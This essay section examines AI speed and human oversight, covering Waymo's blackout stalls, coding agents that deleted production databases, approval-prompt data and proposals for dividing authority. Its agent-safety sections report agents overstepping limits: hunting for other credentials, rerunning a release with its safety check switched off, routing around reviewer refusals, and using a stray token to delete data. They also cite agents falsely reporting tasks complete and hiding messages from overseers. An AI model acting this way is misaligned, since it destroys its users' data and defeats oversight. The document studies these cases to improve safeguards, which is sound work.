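On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software sometimes asked for confirmation first, under a cautious rule from the early days of the service. The car then waited at the intersection for a reply.

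The table combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests rise far above their usual volume, and replies slow down |
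| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of incidents involving driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to be counting stops, since fewer cars were in the area.

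The day's total workload looks manageable, but the requests were bunched. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. If every crossing had taken an agent 30 seconds, the work would have come to about 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of 70 agents. If all 829 cars had sent a request in the same minute, however, 70 agents answering 140 a minute would have needed six minutes to reach the last car. If requests had kept arriving at 200 a minute, the queue would have grown by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would have waited more than four minutes. These figures are rough, because the number of agents dates from February 2026 and the 30 seconds is an assumption.

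The first section treated a person's delay as fixed, but a team's delay depends on its workload. It stays at a few seconds while the team can answer questions faster than they arrive. When the team can't keep up, the delay grows for as long as the surge lasts. The waiting cars probably made matters worse, because a car stopped at an intersection complicates the scene for the next one.

Staffing for the usual load works when cars need help independently of one another. A power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help with the same problem at once. People who approve the actions of many software agents could face the same kind of surge.

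This problem could get worse as the cars improve. Waymo's letter says that requests per mile are falling and that staffing will change accordingly. If routine requests fell by 90% and the company cut its team by the same proportion, seven agents would need an hour to answer 829 simultaneous questions. As Bainbridge's point about operators suggests, fewer people are ready to help when automation needs them less often.

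People who could have intervened from outside also had trouble getting through. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted the company himself. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress and learned during the evening that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

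### One setting in place of hundreds of questions

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions from cars about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. A company manager explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there no longer need to contact an agent at each dark signal. Someone at Waymo now makes one decision for the region instead of answering hundreds of identical questions.

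The setting is a mode, so a wrong setting would affect every car in the region. The damage would probably be mild, because a car that detects a working signal should still obey it. The fix covers only dark signals. An earthquake would raise different questions, about blocked roads or evacuation routes, and might cut the data link. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. Missy Cummings, an academic quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance itself.

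A car's behavior while nobody answers matters at least as much as the size of the team. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if an agent never replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars waited where they were. Waiting was cautious for each car, but together the waiting cars blocked streets, much as relays in Spain protected individual power plants and brought down the grid.

### Wrong answers and questions the car never sends

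A remote agent's quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. People driving five other vehicles also passed the bus.

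Waymo says that its software rejects unsafe suggestions. That safeguard works for a suggested path, which the software can check against its sensor data, for instance to detect a cyclist in the way. It is much weaker for answers to factual questions, because the software sends those questions when its own reading is uncertain and so has little basis for rejecting the answers.

Remote agents have less time to answer when a car is on a freeway. Senator Markey's office concentrates on transmission delay, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 31 metres per second, so the extra 0.2 seconds for a round trip to the Philippines adds six metres. If an agent in either country takes five seconds to look and decide, the car travels another 156 metres.

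In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins describes a car that rolled through a construction site without braking. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes another that tried to pass a police car weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan writes that the manoeuvre also confused him the first time he saw it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

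Hawkins points out that remote advice is too slow at such speeds, but a faster link might not have helped in either case. Remote agents only answer requests, so they can't correct a car that confidently misreads the scene and sends no request. Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet, since that is the only layer fast enough to brake behind a police car.

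## Whether the fast actions of AI software agents have bounded consequences

A driverless car that misreads a scene can damage only what it can reach, and it needs time to get there. Physical distance does not limit an AI agent, which takes a sequence of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A single command may be enough for it to change one customer record or delete all of them.

The worst-case estimate from the first section, speed of change multiplied by response time, works because physical equipment limits the controller in several ways. The table compares these limits with an agent's situation.

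| Restraint | In the water tank | For an agent that writes code, sends messages or changes records |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the actuator | the pipe can add at most 2 mm of level per second | whatever its passwords and access tokens allow, often more than the task needs |
| Rate of change | the valve takes seconds to open | deleting a whole database can take one request |
| Inertia | the tank has to fill before it overflows | none, unless someone has built in a delay |
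| Known state | a gauge shows the level | files and messages that may be out of date |
| One fixed variable | the level | a goal in words, with the steps left open |

The consequences of editing code are easier to bound than those of sending messages or changing records. Code does nothing until someone runs it, and programmers usually keep earlier versions, so a bad edit is easy to undo. Nobody can take back a message that someone has read. The damage from a wrong change to a record depends on whether a copy exists and how long the error goes unnoticed.

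Agents also tend to lack the independent protection that a chemical plant has. A reactor's shutdown system responds to high pressure regardless of the cause, whereas safeguards for agents often judge a command by its wording. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that many different commands can have the same effect. A rule that blocks the usual command for deleting a file therefore leaves other ways to delete it.

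### Holding a level and pursuing a goal

The tank's valve responds to one number, the error in the level, so its corrections shrink near the target and reverse after an overshoot. An agent told to fix a login error has no such number. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses another, until it judges the task complete. The size of a step doesn't depend on how near the goal is, and a later step doesn't necessarily reverse an earlier one.

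An agent that is refused one step may try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents look for alternatives by design after a user denies a request. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but it feels like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea. The AI developer Anthropic keeps an internal log of such behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login failure and began searching for other credentials. Another agent's software release failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with the check switched off.

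Tiny mistakes by software agents can also have very large effects, whereas a level gauge that reads 1% too high throws off the valve's response by a similarly small amount. Zhong and colleagues report a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that character also stands for the user's home directory, and because the agent hadn't marked it as a literal name, the command deleted the home directory.

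Some agents only hold a variable near a target, such as one that adjusts the number of web servers between 2 and 20 to match the number of visitors. The earlier mathematics applies to these agents, but it becomes harder to apply when people also let them restart databases or change access rules.

### 2,880 actions between reviews

An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 2,880 actions in a day. If someone reviews its work once a day and software caps each action at $50, the worst case is a loss of $144,000. Hourly reviews reduce this to 120 actions and $6,000. A $2,000 cap on the day's total limits the loss to that amount however rarely anyone reviews the work, though it also stops the agent after 40 purchases of $50. A cap on each action alone does not limit the total, as was the case with the original MCAS limit.

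This calculation requires a maximum loss for every action. Deleting a customer database has no fixed maximum, because the loss depends on what the records were worth and whether a copy survives. If the agent can delete the database, $144,000 is no longer the worst case, and hourly reviews don't help because a single deletion is enough to cause the loss.

Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's developer interface, and 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent in the example would take about 23 irreversible actions a day. The figure is an average over very different agents, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, which is relatively easy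 to undo, so the irreversible share could rise as agents take on other work.

An agent with few resources can do little financial harm, however many bad deals it makes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a trial at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters in which Claude ran a vending machine with little money at stake. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

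### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how he lost his online course platform on the evening of 26 February 2026. He was setting up another website with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform's record of what exists, called the state file, was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the running system as missing and started to build a second one. He noticed the long list of new equipment, cancelled the job and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

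While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old files to his new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real system. It then proposed having Terraform delete everything listed in that file, since that would be simpler than removing items one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the command run. It deleted the database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with the network around it and all the automatic backups.

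Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he had "over-relied on the AI agent". But he was at the keyboard, reading the agent's explanations, and had already caught one mistake that evening. He didn't notice that one file had been swapped for another, and after that the proposed command looked right to him.

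The other deletion was even faster. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's main database and its backups with one request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent was a programming tool called Cursor, running an Anthropic model. It had found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that the company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion.

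Railway, the hosting company, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Its dashboard kept deleted data for 48 hours, while the interface the agent used deleted it at once. Railway later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company appeared to admit some culpability, while The Daily WTF also criticised PocketOS for where it stored the token.

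Both companies recovered their data with help from their hosting providers, after the backups they could see had vanished. Without that help, Grigorev would have permanently lost the records of his older courses.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In the cases with actual or demonstrated harm and a known outcome, the damage was easy to undo in 31%, took substantial effort to undo in 29% and involved permanent loss in 40%. People are more likely to write about a disaster than about a quick repair, so typical damage is probably less severe than these figures suggest. The figures also don't measure the risk per action.

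The same reports show that the outer loop can be slow to notice harm. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on in 68% of cases as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten found out only later. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely cause until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

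### How much an approval prompt catches

The usual safeguard has been to ask a person before each command that might do harm. This puts the person inside the fast loop, where data from AI developers suggest that people don't stay attentive. Anthropic's post on building its automatic checker reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

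An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the commands are fine. To find out, Anthropic planted errors, as suggested earlier for grid operators who approve AI advice. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

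The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner would. Anthropic also used the result to promote its replacement, in which a second AI model checks each action. The checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of those it let through, so using both would have caught just under 90%. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

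Such checkers remove most of the interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI:

| What happened to 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside a restricted area without approval | 9,280 |
| Went to an automatic reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
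| Refused by the reviewer, after which the agent found another way | 4 |
| Refused by the reviewer, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

At these rates, the agent that takes 2,880 actions a day would ask for approval 207 times a day under the old system, or about once every seven minutes. With the automatic reviewer, it would stop for a person less than once a day.

Experienced users also move away from approving each step. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so a person usually sees a result soon. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise work that goes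 wrong gradually, but it can't stop a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of developers, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue and deadlines as much as from growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that the effort of supervising agents leads developers to approve code they do not fully understand, rather than the reverse. If so, adding prompts could make each review worse. The same users who accept 97% of Claude Code's prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, perhaps because plans are easier to judge and come up less often.

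### Ways to build a bound

The most direct method is to give the agent narrower permissions. With a token that could only manage web addresses, the agent could not have changed PocketOS's database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends matching the rule to the risk by allowing harmless actions, requiring approval for risky ones and blocking some entirely. But it is hard to predict what permissions a task will need. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a finding that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

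Spending caps work if software outside the agent's reach enforces them. Knight Capital had a limit that no software enforced.

Staged release limits how many people a mistake affects. Suppose an agent changes a billing program and the new version overcharges each customer by $30. With 200,000 customers, the overcharges total $6 million. If the company first runs the new version for 1% of them and someone notices the error before the next stage, the total is $60,000. Staged release works poorly for faults that take weeks to appear.

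Reversible storage delays permanent loss, which gives software some of the inertia it otherwise lacks. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through its programming interface would also stay reversible for 48 hours. The window has to be longer than the gap between reviews plus the time someone needs to notice and respond. With daily reviews, 48 hours leaves at least a day to notice and respond. But if an agent deletes an archive at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the data became unrecoverable 15 hours earlier. People notice a deleted live database within minutes, so the window matters most for data they rarely open.

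Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does something similar on a user's computer. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept its own. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes still awaited the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without the system, with fewer interruptions. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the system covers only files. It could not have reversed a request to Railway's servers, although it might have asked the user before letting the agent read the file with the token.

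When nobody can reverse an action, the remaining option is to delay it. A company could hold an agent's outgoing emails for an hour so that a person can cancel them. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

Together these methods make human review practical. If a person needs two minutes to judge an action, reviewing all 2,880 daily actions would take 96 hours. Reviewing the 207 that leave the restricted area would take about seven hours, and reviewing only the 23 irreversible ones would take about 46 minutes. The actions must still be sorted correctly, and Anthropic's engineers report that agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test copy. The storage or payment system should therefore determine which actions count as reversible, because it has the information on whether a copy is kept.

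### An operator who kept the last decision

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a healthcare practice that organised its software this way. AI agents wrote a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking support, and other agents reviewed the code. The operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have checked the code line by line.

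She kept control over what became permanent. She approved or revised each proposed approach, tried the result on a private test version and decided whether it went into use. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions. The system's structure and file permissions kept the agents from reaching the real data. The agents could work at any speed on the test version, and nothing reached patients or staff until she approved it, so her authority didn't depend on keeping up with them.

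This worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but hidden properties were harder to check. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted. In response, she recreated faults on purpose to see whether the tests caught them.

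In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. The agents' permissions were narrow, but this monitor could act without a person's approval. It was a fast inner loop with a bad measurement and no limit on how often it could repeat a repair.

The study covers one platform and one operator, who helped create the rules she described. Ferris and Bonilla compared her account with six months of project records, but they do not claim that the arrangement reduced defects or made the platform secure. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

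### Plants have weak bounds too, and undo has limits

A defender of software agents could reply that the consequences of fast actions in physical plants are not reliably bounded either. The relays in Spain together blacked out a peninsula, and a reactor that heats itself can go beyond what its valves can correct. Physical damage is also usually permanent, whereas a database is easy to copy. A company that uses access tokens with narrow permissions and tests its backups may limit the damage from its agent better than some chemical plants limit the damage from their reactors.

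This is a good reply to the claim that software can't be bounded. But the bounds in a plant are easier to find and change less. An engineer can calculate the most a pipe will carry from its diameter and the supply pressure, and the diameter stays the same from day to day. An agent's reach can grow whenever someone saves another token in a file. PocketOS misjudged what its token could do and found out only when the agent used it.

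Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared together with the database they protected. He now keeps other backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program restores the latest one and runs a query on it. This tests the outcome, which several of the healthcare platform's monitors failed to do.

Even a perfect backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. If a company makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., restoring the backup loses 21 hours of new records. Restoring a whole system can also erase good work that other people did in the meantime. It also doesn't reverse effects outside the system, such as an email customers have read, a payment a bank has made, or a password an attacker has stolen. Zhong and colleagues found leaked secrets in 17% of the harmful cases. The owner can replace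 a leaked password but can't undo what someone has already done with it.

Shutting the agent down has similar limits. It prevents further actions, but it doesn't recall sent messages or cancel scheduled jobs, and it may leave a half-finished change that is worse than either the old state or the new one. Claude Code's automatic checker hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, but this doesn't help with a harmful action the checker has approved. Stopping can also lead to harm. Grigorev was right to cancel the job that was building a second system, but it had already created some equipment, and the database disappeared while the agent was cleaning that up.

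## Proposals to divide authority between AI and people by speed

The operator of the healthcare platform could let AI agents work at any speed because nothing they wrote went into use until she approved it. In 2026, researchers, lawyers and an AI company published broader schemes for dividing decisions between agents and people. Nearly all start from the fact that agents act too fast for anyone to approve each step, but few use speed to choose which decisions people should keep.

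### The template in its strongest form

The simple form of the template gives AI the fast decisions and people the slow ones. In a stronger form, AI acts within targets and limits that people set, revise and revoke at a pace they can manage. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) come closest to the stronger form in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that intervening in an agent's individual actions defeats the purpose of delegating to it, while reviewing only overall results is too coarse to prevent harm. They conclude that supervisors should put most of their effort into instructing the agent beforehand and learning from its record afterwards, two of the functions in Sheridan's account of supervisory control.

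Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining low-priority requests. She writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a case back to her. For example, she might forbid it to accept invitations abroad, ask it to keep good relations with her collaborators, and have it refer any legal threat to her. The ban is a limit in the sense of the first section, but "keep good relations" is much looser than a setpoint.

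The agent's supervisor revises its instructions at several speeds. The agent may ask her about a single action, and she reads its record at the end of a working period. At longer intervals she looks for patterns, or rewrites the instructions because her job has changed. Baum and colleagues require each revision to reach the agent in time for the next inspection to show its effect. Suppose she tightens a rule on Monday, the change takes two weeks to reach the agent, and she reads the record every Friday. On the first Friday she sees no improvement and tightens the rule again, so it may end up stricter than necessary. If a high-risk system can't meet such conditions, Baum and colleagues would postpone its deployment.

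Their account builds on a philosophical theory called meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. Tracking means that the system would behave differently if the relevant people had different reasons. Tracing means that at least one person involved in its design or operation understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. The autothrottle on Asiana 214 failed the tracking condition in HOLD mode, because changing the selected speed no longer changed the thrust. A system can also track narrow reasons and miss broad ones. For example, a self-driving car might brake and merge well but drive too fast for someone who plans to arrive safely rather than quickly. Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions, so a system with a slow supervisor can meet both.

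### What the proposals use to allocate decisions

The latest Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), has a companion report on AI agents. The companion report recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The Singapore government's framework, which the companion report cites, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined boundaries as points for human approval. If an agent proves reliable, people can relax the approval requirements.

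Only a long record can justify much relaxation. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without a mistake, so a clean run of that length can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%. The agent in the previous section took about 23 irreversible actions a day. It would need 13 days to build such a record, and at a 1% error rate it would then make an irreversible mistake about every four days.

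*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it. Duration is only one of them, alongside others such as how much is at stake, how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo the effects, and whether success is a matter of taste. An agent might therefore draft emails freely but need permission to send them. A mathematical proof that software can check needs little supervision. Open-ended research is hard to judge, so it needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight, however slowly it proceeds.

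Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose writing a person's instructions as legal documents that software can apply. A program outside the agent checks each proposed action against them and can allow, deny, forward or escalate it. Only escalated actions take up the responsible person's attention. Blycha and colleagues compare this to setting prices in advance for buying and selling shares, where the resulting trades can fairly be attributed to the person who set the prices. If the person withdraws an agent's authority, every agent working under that agent loses its authority too. But under common law, a deal the agent makes with someone who hasn't heard of the withdrawal may still bind the person, so the other parties have to be told as well as the agent. The scheme is a design, and its empirical validation is still an open question.

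Time is central to two other proposals. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) is about detecting a loss of control over AI from public traces, such as activity in software repositories. Analysts cannot read all the signals in time, so AI screens them first, and people interpret what it flags and decide what to do.

Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, consider pausing agents before consequential decisions take effect. Suppose an agent chooses an outside software library and then writes components and tests that rely on it. If a developer rejects the library after reviewing the finished work, much of that work has to be redone. But if the pause comes too early, the developer may not yet know enough to decide. Reichel and colleagues point out that developers used to reflect while they wrote code, and they lose that time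 when an agent writes it. The proposal draws on a review of 20 sources about slowing down software development, and the researchers have not yet tested it.

### A model of when to take back control

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats handovers between AI and people as an optimisation problem. At any time, either a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much effort to put into checking, or the AI works autonomously with only a small automatic safeguard. The model penalises human control more than AI autonomy and adds a penalty for each handover, and errors make the project worse.

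The model assumes that errors cluster, because an agent that has misread something builds on the misreading. If each error triggers 0.8 further errors on average, one original error results in an average of five errors, including itself. Checking that lowers the 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the total to about 1.7. Recent errors can therefore justify closer checking even when the project looks healthy again, and a period with few errors can justify handing control back to the agent.

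Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster, using records of coding agents and 950 benchmark runs. In both datasets, a model that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than one that did not. They call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels in the coding records are provisional.

The results on handover come from a simulation, in which a program learned when to switch regimes. Its score, where higher is better, was -93.6 when the AI started in charge, compared with -98.1 if the AI stayed in charge throughout. When the person started in charge, the program scored -94.7, compared with -96.0 for a person who kept control. How much of the time the person was in charge depended heavily on the assumptions:

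| Simulation, starting with the AI in charge | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| Errors trigger half as many further errors as in the standard case | 0.9% |
| Standard case | 46.4% |
| Errors trigger 1.5 times as many | 73.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower than standard | 76.0% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher than standard | 13.7% |

The higher cost of human control cut the share of time the person was in charge by more than two thirds, although errors were no less contagious than in the standard case. The model assumes that the person is more reliable and learns of errors promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that late detection would let errors accumulate. Takeovers in the model happen after a random wait, so it can't represent an emergency stop.

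### If AI is faster at the slow decisions too

Dividing authority by speed is difficult because AI can also make the slow decisions faster than people. Software already schedules power stations a day ahead and computes refinery setpoints every few hours, though people would have time to do both. If a decision can wait an hour, a person has time to make it, but that alone does not show that a person should make it instead of a program that needs one second.

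The best reply is that people may have other grounds for keeping a decision. There are three possible grounds:

- Time: people can make the decision before the outcome is fixed.
- Competence: people make it better.
- Entitlement: the decision belongs to them, for example because of their role or because they have to answer for the result.

Load shedding on a power grid shows that speed alone doesn't determine who should make a decision. Operators have no time to choose which districts to cut off, and a program might well choose ones that cause less economic damage than the engineers' choice would. But who loses power is a public matter, so the decision still belongs to people, who make it in advance. The people entitled to decide therefore don't have to be present when the action happens. Having enough time to make a decision is not in itself a reason to give it to people, although a lack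 of time can rule them out.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) connects time with entitlement. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem and stop it while they can still change the outcome, and says those people should be accountable if they fail to use that capacity. The table shows which ground each proposal mainly relies on.

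| Proposal | Main ground | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | competence | approval requirements relax as an agent proves reliable |
| Tomašev and colleagues | competence | closer oversight where mistakes are serious or hard to check |
| Yan and colleagues | competence | the person is more reliable but costs more |
| *Signals in the Noise* | time, then competence | AI screens what people can't read in time, and people judge what it flags |
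| Reichel and colleagues | time | a pause keeps the chance to change a decision |
| Baum and colleagues | entitlement | the instructions come from the person's role |
| Blycha and colleagues | entitlement | only the legally responsible people can widen an agent's authority |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | entitlement and time | a named person must be able to stop the action and must answer for it |

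Competence is the least durable ground for reserving decisions for people, because it weakens as AI improves. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom Blycha and colleagues cite, describe a "tautological challenge" in relying on people to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people may never allow agents to make moral decisions on their own. They base this on present agents being bad at such decisions rather than on a human entitlement to make them, so the argument would not apply to better agents.

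An agent can earn more freedom by being reliable only if its freedom was limited because of doubts about its competence. A good record wouldn't entitle it to decide which districts lose power. In the research-group example, the leader owes an explanation to a student whom the agent has wronged, even if the leader took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, and it doesn't depend on whether the leader could have handled the student's request better than the agent.

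When people decide worse than the software would, someone bears the consequences. People's entitlement to decide is therefore a stronger reason to let them choose purposes and limits than to have them approve routine steps.

### Many small actions can change the goal

Suppose the leader's agent declines 10 of 30 meeting requests in a week, including 5 of the 6 from students. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent has turned down 83% of their requests and 21% of everyone else's. The group ends up supervising its students less, though nobody decided that it should. This drift is Baum and colleagues' example. In a company or government, the same process could change a policy without anyone choosing to change it.

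People can respond by setting limits on totals and inspecting patterns. Blycha and colleagues, for instance, propose ceilings for a whole group of agents, so that agents that each stay within their own allowance can't together exceed a set amount. In the students' case, a weekly count would reveal the problem at once, but only if someone thought to count students separately, and the leader had never written down that supervising them came first. Baum and colleagues consider discovering such unwritten priorities a main purpose of inspection.

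Here the harm before that discovery is one bad week, and she can offer the students new appointments. If the agent had instead sent a confidential manuscript to six people, each time for a plausible reason, she couldn't retrieve the copies. She would need a limit beforehand, such as approving every recipient herself. Inspecting patterns works for gradual changes that people can reverse, but permanent changes need a cap on their total.

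### A supervisor who reads the agent's own account

A person who supervises mainly through records depends on whoever writes them. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it wasn't. Bengio and colleagues add that the reasoning an agent writes out doesn't always match the reasoning behind its action.

The natural remedy is to measure the result separately, as a reactor's shutdown system does with its own pressure sensors. This works well when the result is something a person can check directly, such as whether a backup restores. It is harder when the monitor must be another AI system. Blycha and colleagues cite findings that language models rate their own output more favourably than other models' output, and that agents can hide messages to each other from an overseer. They would therefore let a monitor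 that learns from past decisions restrict an agent's authority or ask for further approval, but never expand that authority. A faulty monitor could still miss a harmful action or block a useful one.

Screening by AI creates a similar dependence because people can judge only the signals that reach them, although *Signals in the Noise* says that AI-assisted monitoring is not a delegation of judgement. Suppose a program reads 100,000 signals a day, flags 100 and misses 10 that matter. An analyst who checked 100 of the unflagged signals at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the 10. Planting known cases in the stream would reveal the miss rate much sooner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing human reviewers in the same way.

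### Instructions in words

Instructions to an agent usually leave gaps, whereas a setpoint of 55 °C leaves little to interpret. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs an online business, with a ceiling on the value of each transaction and a list of approved counterparties. The agent could give a misleading price without breaking either rule. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme.

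Adding more rules helps only up to a point. The research leader may let her agent decline unsolicited press requests, but she might not want it to decline one from a long-standing collaborator who also works as a journalist. Baum and colleagues argue that no list of rules can be complete, because the same fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another.

A defender of the template can point out that managers also instruct employees in words and rarely specify everything. Baum and colleagues reply that employees learn unwritten expectations from training and coworkers, and a manager can check in conversation whether an employee has understood. An agent has no professional background, and talking to it may not change how it acts later.

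Designers can partly make up for the limits of exact rules. Blycha and colleagues would pair an exact rule with a broader standard, such as not misleading customers, and have a second program judge each action against the standard. An action that satisfies the rule but seems to break the standard would go to a person. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous, instead of carrying them out automatically.

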